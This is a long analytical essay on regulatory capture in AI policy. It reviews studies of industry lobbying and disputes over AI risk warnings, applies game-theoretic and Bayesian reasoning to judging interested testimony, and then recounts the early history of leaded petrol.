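| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others |
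| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research, or supplying the computing power that it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Choosing which facts about AI systems to release |
| Status | 7 | Using technical or social prestige to win officials over |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored content, hosting events with news outlets |

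Agenda-setting leaves little evidence because it happens before anyone drafts a law. The companies argued, among other things, that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this kind of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety rules and winning the race. He argues that racing without safety rules does not make a country more competitive. Officials can sincerely believe in the Regulation Sacrifice, but the belief is useful to every AI company that wants fewer rules.

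Companies also tried to choose what was debated. A former congressional staffer said that they liked to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treated diversity in generated pictures as the main test of ethics, when it was a small part of the problem.

The findings on academic capture resemble the tobacco story, except that, according to the former staffer, companies often support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Each researcher can then be honest while the field still leans towards the industry, because researchers who agree with it have more money and larger platforms.

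Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and a broad exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act. Only three discussed the use of policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet made their products commercially successful, so they had no market to protect. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds, because Anthropic now has investors and revenue to protect. The second still holds in part, because a start-up that can't afford the computers would be kept out even without a licensing requirement.

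Some companies wanted to move legal duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses game theory to show how this can backfire, even though a business such as a hospital knows more than the developer about how it will use the model. In the paper's game, the regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the developer, for the specialist firm that adapts the technology, or for both. The developer then chooses how safe and how capable to make the technology before the specialist takes over.

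A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no standard would. One explanation is that the developer can do less safety work if it knows the law will force the specialist to do it. Suitable standards for both firms work better because each can count on the other to do its share, and both safety and performance can then be higher than they would be without regulation. This result comes from a simplified game and does not show how often the effect occurs in real markets. Still, it means that a company can support regulation while proposing a version that makes its products less safe.

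The interviews are weak evidence about how common each practice is. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and they found some through people they knew. The sample included no current employees of AI developers, so nobody could describe lobbying from the inside. Ten of the 17 interviews were with organisations that try to shape policy or pay others to, and some of these compete with companies for officials' attention. The list that Wei showed the interviewees may also have reminded them of channels they wouldn't have brought up themselves. It covered methods but not aims, so they had no similar reminder about competition.

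The study was also designed to look for harmful influence and left out cases in which industry advice improved a policy. Its main result is therefore only that, in early 2024, most of a small group of informed outsiders thought weak rules were the bigger danger, though most also thought the industry had not yet captured US policy.

### What 100 news articles contained

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they call for policymakers to treat the AI industry's influence as an emergency. Their evidence is 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, which they identified in 100 news articles.

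Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to decide which mechanisms to look for. Drawing on research into tobacco, oil and drug companies, they settled on 27. These include lobbying, the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs, retaliation against whistleblowers, and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of ethics but does little about it.

They took 75 of the articles from Reuters coverage around four events between late 2023 and early 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. Two members of the team read each article separately and labelled the mechanisms they found.

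The largest group of mechanisms involved shaping public discussion and knowledge. The next largest involved evading the law, mostly by disregarding existing laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour, or by interpreting them in contentious ways. In 49 of the articles, the team also found arguments that seemed to justify capture. The most common, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15. A less common argument was that governments should let the technology mature before regulating it, which resembles the tobacco companies' request for more research.

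The results depend heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of articles from the private forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the forum's articles and 5% of Reuters'. Researchers who worry about capture probably share articles about lobbying, while a news agency covering a summit reports speeches and announcements. Neither collection shows how much lobbying took place. News reports miss most private meetings, and Birhane and colleagues argue that the press relies too much on the industry. They cite an analysis of the New York Times in which 67% of the quotations came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6% from civil society.

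The labels were also hard to apply. The two readers initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any labels they could not agree on. This removes simple mistakes, but another team using the same instructions might have reached a different total.

A deeper problem is that many of the labels assume an answer to the question of what serves the public. A company that calls a rule unfair is "playing victim", even if the rule is unfair. An official who repeats an industry argument and ignores others is counted as a case of government "adopting industry framing", even if the argument is correct. Breaking copyright law may deserve punishment, but it does not influence a policymaker, so it is not capture under the definition that Wei and colleagues use.

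Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or show that any mechanism changed a law. The 249 instances are better read as a catalogue of conduct that can lead to capture. The catalogue is useful because it includes many ways of avoiding rules, which a search for entry barriers would miss.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

Anthropic and OpenAI have announced that their products might endanger humanity, whereas tobacco companies denied that theirs killed people. The announcements are puzzling if the AI industry profits from doubt about harm. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, offered an explanation to the Associated Press in September 2026. She said that people were again discussing existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival, while neglecting existing risks, and pointed out that militaries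 use AI systems to kill people. The agency's report, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), names mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres as other subjects that the companies would find less comfortable.

The financial logic is plausible. A rule about superintelligence mostly restricts products that nobody sells yet, while a rule about copyright or privacy can impose costs on products that already earn money. If legislators spend their limited time on extreme risks, the companies could benefit even if every executive sincerely believes in those risks. This logic applies best to vague proposals, however. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block new models, which could cost Anthropic more than many privacy rules would.

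Google is a better example of a company that disliked hearing about present harms. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, co-wrote a paper about the drawbacks of ever larger language models, including bias and energy use. She lost her job in the dispute that followed. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation.

Safety work can help companies avoid regulation. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that techniques companies present as protecting privacy, reducing bias or making AI safer also serve as tools of legal influence. One of their examples is synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. It can protect people's privacy, but a company that uses it may also argue that privacy law no longer applies, because the records describe nobody in particular. Whether this is evasion depends on how well the technique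 works, since a company that really protects people has met the purpose of the law by other means.

Yew and Judge both had positions at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded to study how people can keep control of advanced AI. Their criticism therefore comes from within the field of AI safety. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, criticises the field from outside and warns that the word "safety" can make AI that exploits people look respectable. Both works are about how companies use the word, and their arguments would hold whether or not the extreme risks are real.

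The distraction argument also includes a factual claim, that attention to extreme risks reduces attention to present harms. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied one setting where this might have happened, six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She analysed 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Eight of them spoke for technology companies, and she lists five others with past or present ties to the industry.

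Leach did find that present harms got too little attention, but she blamed three ideas other than extinction: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it to defend American values. Sam Altman told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but added that current systems couldn't. At a later hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Leach interpreted the testimony alone and illustrated her themes with selected quotations, so she can't say how often each idea came up. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which suggests that the senators paid some attention to present harms.

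Other evidence points the same way. Birhane and colleagues found 11 recurring arguments that they thought were used to justify capture. Extreme risk was not among them, even though the articles they studied covered the UK summit, which was largely about extreme risk. An expert told Wei and colleagues that executives who opposed regulation often played down the danger, saying that the people who build AI understand it and so aren't afraid of it. The ethics researcher in the same study thought that companies diverted attention from policing, surveillance and military uses by talking about text and image generators. That supports Shoker's complaint about military AI, though the distraction is different.

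The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts the public from immediate harms. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. Those participants became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments can't show how years of lobbying might affect a legislature, where attention is limited more by time than by concern. Even so, the result counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which concern about one danger reduces concern about another.

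Present and extreme risks have also become harder to separate. The Associated Press report lists "uncontrolled hacking incidents" among the subjects that companies wanted to turn attention away from. Yet Amodei draws attention to one such incident, the attack on Hugging Face, by using it as his main evidence that something much worse could follow.

### Whether fear impresses investors

Anyone who calls a product dangerously powerful is also claiming that it is powerful. According to ABC News, Anthropic and OpenAI were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital before going public. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who left Anthropic that month, had called for a pause in development. The companies used his resignation post to publicise their own safety efforts.

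The timing fits the theory, but it also fits others. The hacking incidents in the summer of 2026 would have given sincere people a reason to speak up. Anthropic told the agency that it had been asking for regulation for several years, so the stock-market listing can't explain when the company started asking, though it could explain why it became louder. OpenAI said it had paused training of its most advanced models. An investor who believed the warnings might also expect lawsuits, delays and new laws, none of which raises the value of a share. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare what executives told the public about danger with what they told investors in private.

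### People who worried before there was money in it

The main reply to both suspicions is that the fear is older than the companies. The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control eventually. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither Turing nor Good could have been trying to attract investors to them.

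Turing and Good wrote about the danger of intelligent machines before today's AI companies existed, so those companies didn't invent the fear for commercial reasons, though they may have exploited it. The fear's age doesn't make it correct, since Turing and Good were reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

People outside the companies share the concern today, and some of them have asked for more than the companies wanted. Leach notes that Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Both have their own interests, including reputations built partly on these warnings, and Leach classes Bengio as part of both the technology industry and academia. But a pause would have stopped the leading companies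 from training their next products, and Amodei still thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. Russell, Bengio and Amodei testified at the same Senate hearing that July. Blumenthal told them he didn't think a pause was going to happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

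## The view that a hazard must be judged on its own evidence, and how to test for capture

The two suspicions described so far are that some people profit from strict rules and others from weak ones. A third view is that profit can't settle whether a technology is dangerous, because a claim is true or false whoever gains from it. Few people would dispute that principle, but most of us can't inspect an unreleased AI model. We have to rely on someone's word, so it matters what that person stands to gain.

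### The genetic fallacy

Nazi Germany restricted smoking, but that is no reason to think smoking is harmless. As the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out, we have overwhelming evidence, independent of the Nazis, that it is harmful. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it.

In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. We would be mistaken to infer from this that her position is wrong. If the position had instead cost her campaign money, we might admire her courage, but we still couldn't infer that she was right.

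Showing that a belief has a bad origin usually removes a reason to hold it without supplying a reason to reject it. Klement compares an unreliable source to a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is still right half the time. A source's claim is probably false only if the source is wrong much more often than it is right. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare. A critic who shows that Anthropic would profit from fear of AI has therefore shown, at most, that its warnings are no more reliable than the eight-ball's answers. The critic still needs separate evidence that AI is safe.

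However, pointing to a motive is a fair reply to one kind of argument. People sometimes reason that a belief is probably true because its truth best explains why someone holds it. For example, they may say that the heads of AI companies wouldn't warn the public about their own products unless the danger were real. This argument already appeals to the origin of a belief, and Klement thinks such arguments can be sound. A critic can answer it by offering another explanation for the warnings, such as the hope of a law that hinders competitors. The critic commits the fallacy only by then concluding that the danger is imaginary.

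Whether we can ignore a belief's origins altogether depends on what else we know. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, quotes Nietzsche's view that belief in God "falls away" once we understand how it arose. The post replies that, strictly speaking, the origin of a belief is irrelevant to its truth, provided that we have an independent justification for it. We have such a justification for believing that smoking is harmful, but most people with an opinion about superintelligence have none for theirs.

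### When we have to take someone's word

Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry in an online guide to bad arguments, distinguishes arguments from testimony. Anyone can check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, so it doesn't matter who made the argument. But if a witness reports something we can't check, the witness's honesty and competence are part of the evidence.

*The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the website GreaterWrong, gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. We can't search all the positions that Deep Blue searched, so if we trust its recommended move, it is because we know how its program works. Similarly, to judge an AI company's statements about its own models, we need to know how the company decides what to publish, including the part its financial interests play.

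Most warnings about AI combine evidence that outsiders can check with evidence that they can't. When Amodei writes that a swarm of AI agents could soon be capable of taking over the internet, he argues partly from the attack on Hugging Face, which outsiders have investigated. His forecast of six to twelve months presumably also draws on what he knows about unreleased models. Amodei's fortune is a reason to be careful with the forecast, but not to dismiss the argument from the attack.

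### How much an interested party can tell us

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that take no money or effort to make, don't commit the speaker to anything and can't be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker knows more and wants a different outcome. The listener can usually learn something, but the speaker has to be vague.

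A simple case shows why. Suppose a technology's danger lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and only a company knows the value. The government wants the strictness of its rule to match the danger. The company gains from restriction, so it always wants a rule 10 points stricter than the government does. If the government believed the company's exact figures, the company would add 10 to the true value. The government would then learn to subtract 10, the company would start adding 20, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

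Now suppose that the company can say only "low" or "high". The government takes "low" to mean 0 to 30 and "high" to mean 30 to 100, and it sets the rule at the midpoint, which is 15 or 65. If the danger is exactly 30, the company would like a rule of 40. That is 25 points away from both 15 and 65, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. At any lower danger it prefers the rule of 15, and at any higher danger it prefers 65. The company therefore has no reason to lie. In general, the boundary between "low" and "high" has to be at

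50 − 2 × (how much stricter the company wants the rule to be).

If the company wants a rule 25 points too strict, the boundary reaches zero. The company would then say "high" whatever the danger, and the government would learn nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved that, under certain assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' interests become more alike.

In this example, "low" narrows the danger to a range of 30 points, while "high" leaves a range of 70. A company that profits from alarm is therefore more informative when it says the danger is low. The reverse holds for a company that wants rules 10 points too lax. Its boundary is at 70, so "high" narrows the danger to between 70 and 100. This assumes that the government knows what the company wants, but people disagree even about whether AI companies would gain or lose from restriction.

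Many public statements are not quite cheap talk, because lying can have consequences. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, notes that most earlier theory assumed that people could either lie freely or only withhold the truth. A stock-market prospectus falls between these extremes, since investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore better evidence than an essay would be, but mainly against the suspicion that the company is hiding risks. Investors sue over risks a company left out and seldom over risks it exaggerated, so lawyers have good reason to include every danger they can think of.

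### Setting interested parties against each other

Courts hear both sides of a case so that each can expose what the other conceals. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when this works for parties who can withhold evidence but can't forge it. They found that a sufficiently shrewd and well-informed listener may not need to hear an opposing side. If a regulator knows that a company ran five safety tests and the company publishes three, the regulator can assume that the other two went badly. A company with five good results will therefore publish all of them. A regulator who doesn't know how many tests the company ran can't make this inference.

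If the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition between them can make up for what a less expert listener doesn't know. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the principle that if, for every possible truth, some party wants it known and can prove it, the truth comes out. AI might seem to meet this condition. If frontier models are dangerous, the companies that want regulation would like to prove it, and if they are harmless, the investors who oppose regulation would like to prove that.

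But the two sides don't have the same access to the facts. Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate the problem with two drug companies, each of which can reveal only whether its own drug works. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients, and if both do, each sells to 34%. If only one does, it sells to 20%, because most patients learn that its drug doesn't suit them, and its competitor sells to 40%. So both companies keep quiet, although both would earn more if they agreed to be open. If each could also test the other's drug, it would publish the results and patients would learn everything.

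AI developers can test one another's released models, but each knows far more than its competitors about its own unreleased ones. Outside evaluators with access to those unreleased models would help, as long as they can publish what they find. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out other people's evidence with useless messages, but the history of tobacco research suggests that a rich industry can.

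The result is also weaker when the parties can distort the truth but are harmed by doing so. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari 2021) models two fully informed advisers who want opposite decisions and who suffer more for bigger lies, for instance through damage to their reputations. The advisers always distort the truth in some cases, and the listener can't plausibly count on learning the whole truth. When the facts are extreme enough, both advisers report them honestly, because a lie big enough to change the decision would do the liar too much harm. In less extreme cases they may contradict each other, and the listener can infer only that at least one is misreporting and that the truth lies somewhere in between. The halfway point isn't necessarily the best guess. The listener should demand more proof from one adviser than from the other, depending on what each stands to gain and how much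 lying would harm each.

Adding a second biased source can make a listener worse off if that source can lie with little consequence. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026), a listener with one biased source gains access to another with the opposite bias. The listener reliably benefits if the newcomer faces serious enough consequences for lying, because it can then expose the first source's distortions while adding few of its own. Sanesi and Vaccari conclude that "Plurality and accountability are complements." For the AI dispute, this suggests that a hearing with witnesses from both sides is more useful if they testify under oath, or if someone later checks what they said.

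### An example with numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing an estimate when new evidence arrives. Suppose that before hearing from any company, we think there is a 20% chance that some hazard is real. Then a firm endorses the warning. The new estimate is

(chance that the hazard is real and the firm endorses the warning) ÷ (chance that the firm endorses it at all).

In this invented example, 20% of warnings are true. A firm that would gain from restriction endorses a warning with probability 0.9 if the hazard is real and 0.8 if it isn't. Its endorsement therefore raises the probability that the hazard is real from 20% to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 22%. A firm that would lose from restriction endorses a warning with probability 0.3 if the hazard is real and 0.03 if it isn't. The table applies these figures to 1,000 warnings, of which 200 are true, and counts a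 firm as denying the hazard whenever it doesn't endorse the warning.

| What we hear | True warnings (of 200) | False warnings (of 800) | Chance that the hazard is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that gains endorses | 180 | 640 | 22% |
| Firm that gains denies | 20 | 160 | 11% |
| Firm that loses endorses | 60 | 24 | 71% |
| Firm that loses denies | 140 | 776 | 15% |

When a firm that gains from a restriction says the hazard is real, the estimated probability of the hazard barely changes, because the firm would probably have said so anyway. A denial from a firm that loses is nearly as uninformative for the same reason. Ethyl denied for decades that its lead additive for petrol was dangerous, as a company in its position would be expected to do whether or not the danger was real. An admission from such a firm is far more informative, because in this example it is ten times as likely when the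 hazard is real as when it isn't.

The endorsement from the firm that gains still slightly raises the estimated probability that the hazard is real. Most of the warnings it endorses are false, but only because most warnings in the example are false. For its endorsement to count against the hazard, the firm would have to endorse a larger share of false warnings than of true ones. This could happen, since a company might prefer to talk about imaginary dangers and keep quiet about real ones that could get it sued. But a critic would have to show that it was happening, and evidence that the company profits from alarm isn't enough.

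More endorsements from firms that stand to gain don't raise the estimate much. If four such firms endorsed the warning independently, it would rise to about 29%. Four AI companies that read one another's statements and face the same investors are not independent, so their joint appeal should raise it less.

In practice, the hard part is deciding whether a firm would gain or lose from restriction. If we thought an AI company equally likely to do either, its endorsement would move the estimate to about 27%. The 71% also depends on the endorsement truly being against the firm's interest. If a firm that would lose from restriction wanted a reputation for responsibility, and so endorsed false warnings with probability 0.15 instead of 0.03, its endorsement would move the estimate only to 33%.

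### What it takes to prove capture

Judging the hazard is not enough, because a rule against a real hazard may still favour the companies that lobbied for it. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, complains that scholars have accepted rather weak evidence of capture. They often show only that a policy matches what an industry wanted. That could happen because the industry captured the regulator, because the industry and the public wanted the same thing, or because officials had good reasons to consider the industry's circumstances.

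In their introduction to the same book, Carpenter and Moss set out a stricter standard. Someone who alleges capture should state a model of the public interest, show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry deliberately acted to bring about this shift and plausibly caused a good part of it.

The model of the public interest has to be specific enough that someone could prove it wrong. "The law should protect people" is too vague, because almost any law fits it. Carpenter and Moss mention two possible measures, what democratic majorities repeatedly choose and what economists calculate to be best for overall welfare, but don't choose between them. The two can conflict, since voters might want a strict AI law that an economist considers too expensive. They would then disagree about where capture had occurred.

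To show that policy moved, we need some idea of what it would have been otherwise. Stigler thought we could infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss give the example of US limits on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply, and he presumed they now valued the expense as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but American laws are also hard to change once they exist, and the public may simply have wanted clean air in cotton mills.

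Proving that the industry caused the move is even harder, because companies seldom document their influence where outsiders can see it. Even a frank document may prove less than it seems to. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would come to see things the railroads' way and would satisfy the public while supervising them in name only. Scholars have long quoted his letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows what one interested man expected, not what the commission did, and they caution against inferring capture from motive alone.

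Hardly any case passes the whole test. The closest US case Carpenter and Moss can find is the Civil Aeronautics Board's exclusion of new airlines, but they think proof of the airlines' part in it "remains elusive". They admit that such a high standard will miss some real capture, but they believe false diagnoses are currently the more common error. They apply the same standard when the alleged result is too little regulation. They also allow that unions or activists can capture a rule, for instance by getting more safety than the public would choose to pay for. AI safety groups might do this too.

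### Five questions to ask before the proof arrives

Nobody can apply the full standard to a law that doesn't exist yet, and legislators have to decide before historians finish their work. But legislators can ask easier questions that bear on each part of the standard, and they should ask them about a rule's opponents as well as its supporters.

1. Who gains from this particular text? "AI regulation" favours nobody until someone writes down who must do what, and a licence keeps out more competitors than a reporting duty does. It also matters who would gain if the text failed. The count should include officials, professions and campaign groups as well as companies.

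2. Does the evidence of hazard survive without interested sources? Set aside every claim that depends on the word of someone who profits from it, and see what is left. Experiments that outsiders have repeated can stay, whoever paid for them, and so can accident records and admissions by people who lose from making them. Then do the same with the evidence of safety. If little remains on either side, the hazard is unknown, which is different from its being absent.

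3. What have the parties lobbied for and paid for? A speech in favour of regulation is close to cheap talk, while an amendment that a company's lobbyists hand to a legislator shows what the company wants. If the two conflict, the amendment is better evidence. A company can honestly support one bill and oppose another, however, so it is necessary to read what the bills would have done.

4. Would a neutral drafter choose these thresholds and exemptions? Imagine a safety law for fuel tanks that permanently exempts tanks built before it passed. Old tanks are more likely to leak, so someone who cared only about leaks would hardly write that exemption, but the owners of old tanks would. A neutral drafter might still give them a few years to make repairs. The test is whether the stated purpose of the law can explain its details.

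5. What has anyone given up? Someone who loses money, a job or a competitive advantage by making a claim probably believes it. The loss has to be real, and it has to be one that the person wouldn't have suffered anyway. Even then it is evidence of sincerity, and sincere people can be wrong. A sacrifice is better evidence of a hazard when the person making it was in a position to know.

It is best to weigh the evidence of a hazard before asking who would profit from a rule, because it is easy to read the evidence less fairly after learning the answer. If the hazard is real but the rule's wording favours one company, legislators can rewrite it. If the hazard is imaginary, they should drop the rule, however unselfish its supporters are. If the hazard is real but there is no rule, lobbying records may show whether the industry prevented one.

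### When the charge of capture serves an interest

Those who allege capture may have their own interest in making the claim, as Wei and colleagues suspected of some firms in the AI debate. Carpenter and Moss notice that such accusations often come with a demand to abolish the rule or the agency rather than repair it. They also describe a widespread belief that nobody can prevent capture, and suspect that some of this fatalism is "strategic". An industry that dislikes a rule can argue against it by claiming that all rules end up serving industry.

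Christine Todd Whitman, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, made a similar point in her endorsement of Carpenter and Moss's book. She wrote that people often use the term "regulatory capture" to question a regulation without trying to understand the science behind it. As a former regulator, she had her own reasons to resent the accusation, but her description fits any argument that judges whether a rule is needed only by who profits from it.

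Scholars can make the same leap with no money at stake. In 2002 Simeon Djankov, then an economist at the World Bank, and three co-authors compared how countries regulate the creation of new businesses. They found no visible public benefit from strict rules and concluded that politicians and officials gained most from them. The bank went on to promote looser rules around the world. Carpenter and Moss object that the study allowed only for good regulation in the public interest and bad regulation that someone had captured, which leaves out a rule that does some good but also favours an industry.

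The reasoning behind the invented numbers for the hazard also applies to the accusation of capture. An investor who would lose money from an AI law is likely to call it capture whether or not it is, so the accusation alone should change our estimate very little. But concluding from the investor's motive that the accusation is false would repeat the genetic fallacy. If the investor says that a particular clause would ruin start-ups, anyone can check that claim by reading the clause and estimating what it would cost them.

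### Whether equal suspicion leads to doing nothing

Suspecting every witness equally can help one side much more than the other. If there is no law yet and legislators discount all the testimony, there will continue to be no law, and the opponents of regulation will get what they wanted without having to win the argument. Tobacco companies benefited in this way from making the science look like a quarrel between rival experts.

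One answer is that discounting a witness doesn't mean ignoring the hazard. In the example with Bayes' rule, the estimate starts at 20% and is still about 15% after a firm that would lose from restriction denies the danger. Whether 15% is enough to justify a rule depends on what is at stake. Suppose that the hazard, if real, would cause $100 billion of damage, and that a rule costing $5 billion would prevent half of it. The rule is worth its cost whenever

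(chance that the hazard is real) × $50 billion > $5 billion,

which means whenever the chance is above 10%. Legislators could pass this rule without deciding which witnesses to believe. If the damage were only $20 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%. An endorsement from a firm that gains would then leave them well short, while one from a firm that loses would be enough.

Advocates of a rule can also abuse this reasoning, because they can always name a larger disaster. If the alleged damage were $10 trillion, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough to cover the rule's cost. Legislators therefore need disinterested evidence of how large the damage would be, how likely it is, and whether the rule would prevent half of it. They should also count the harm that a rule does by delaying useful products, which its supporters have little reason to mention. When the figures are very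 uncertain, legislators can begin with cheap, easily reversed measures, such as a duty to report accidents, and use what they learn to decide whether to go further.

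## Leaded petrol: fifty years in which the industry blocked restriction

In January 1926 a committee of American scientists found no good reason to ban leaded petrol, but urged the government to keep studying whether it was dangerous. The government let the studies lapse. For the next forty years, scientists paid by the makers of the lead additive did most of the research. By the early 1970s American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year.

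### An additive worth three cents a gallon

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark ignites it. Compressing the mixture more gets more work out of each gallon, but it made the petrol of the 1910s burn too violently, causing a metallic knock that could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), and his assistant Thomas Midgley spent about five years looking for a way to stop the knock. Iodine worked at 3% of the fuel, and aniline, a chemical found in dyes, at 2%. On 9 December 1921 they found that tetraethyl lead worked at about 0.08%. The historian Kovarik (2005) reports in *Ethyl* that a penny's worth treated a gallon.

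Midgley knew that alcohol also stopped knock when it made up 10% to 20% of the fuel. That October he had driven to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on a blend with 30% alcohol and praised its "tremendous advantages". But GM couldn't patent alcohol, and anyone with a still could make it, as the journalist Jamie Kitman pointed out in The Nation in 2000. A patent on the lead additive would bring in money on every gallon that contained it.

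Midgley worked out how much in March 1923. He expected leaded petrol to take at least 20% of the American market and to earn three cents a gallon before costs. Americans were buying about 6 billion gallons a year, so by Kovarik's calculation the business would bring in

6 billion gallons × 20% × $0.03 = $36 million a year,

and more than two-thirds of that would be profit.

Midgley wrote this letter from Florida, where he had gone to recover from lead poisoning. Three months earlier the US surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, had asked Pierre du Pont whether lead in exhaust might endanger public health. Du Pont's family controlled more than a third of GM's shares, and his company, DuPont, had agreed to make the additive. Midgley replied that the companies had considered the matter seriously but had no experimental data. He still expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. Drivers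 in Dayton, Ohio, bought the first leaded petrol in February 1923.

### The deaths at Bayway, and a study that GM controlled

By the autumn of 1924 several workers who made the additive had died in Dayton and at a DuPont plant in New Jersey, although few people outside the companies knew. That August GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, which later became Exxon, formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the product, and Standard began making it at its Bayway refinery in New Jersey. DuPont engineers who visited in September found the safety precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential company report. In late October workers there started to hallucinate, snatching at winged insects that weren't there, and some became so violent that they were put in straitjackets. At least five died and more than 30 went to hospital. A supervisor suggested that the men "probably went insane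 because they worked too hard".

Midgley met the press on 30 October. He poured the fluid over his hands, held a bottle under his nose for a minute, and blamed the injuries on workers who had ignored instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey still banned sales of leaded petrol.

The deaths proved that the concentrated additive was a violent poison, but did not show what would happen to people who breathed exhaust from petrol containing less than one part in a thousand of it. The companies kept making this distinction. It was reasonable, but the main research on exhaust was a GM-funded animal study by the US Bureau of Mines. GM's agreement with the bureau prohibited progress reports, and the company later obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. The bureau released its findings the day after Midgley's press conference and called the danger of lead building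 up in the streets "seemingly remote".

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, known for her work on industrial disease, objected that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect in them. The animals had therefore missed the exposure that people in a busy street would get. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had turned down GM's offer to fund a study because he wanted more freedom. In April 1925 he predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost universal before the public noticed (Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*).

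### One day in Washington

Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and on the 20th more than 100 people met in Washington to discuss the hazard. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Surgeon General Cumming told them that no federal law gave him power over the product, even if it proved harmful. Only the states and cities could restrict it.

DuPont's general manager admitted workers had died, but he believed the company had now made its plants safe. A Navy commander said he had flown for ten hours with leaded exhaust blowing in his face and felt no ill effects. He added that the Navy had no other satisfactory aviation fuel. Health officials in Ohio had asked about illness at filling stations and found none. Henderson replied that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead.

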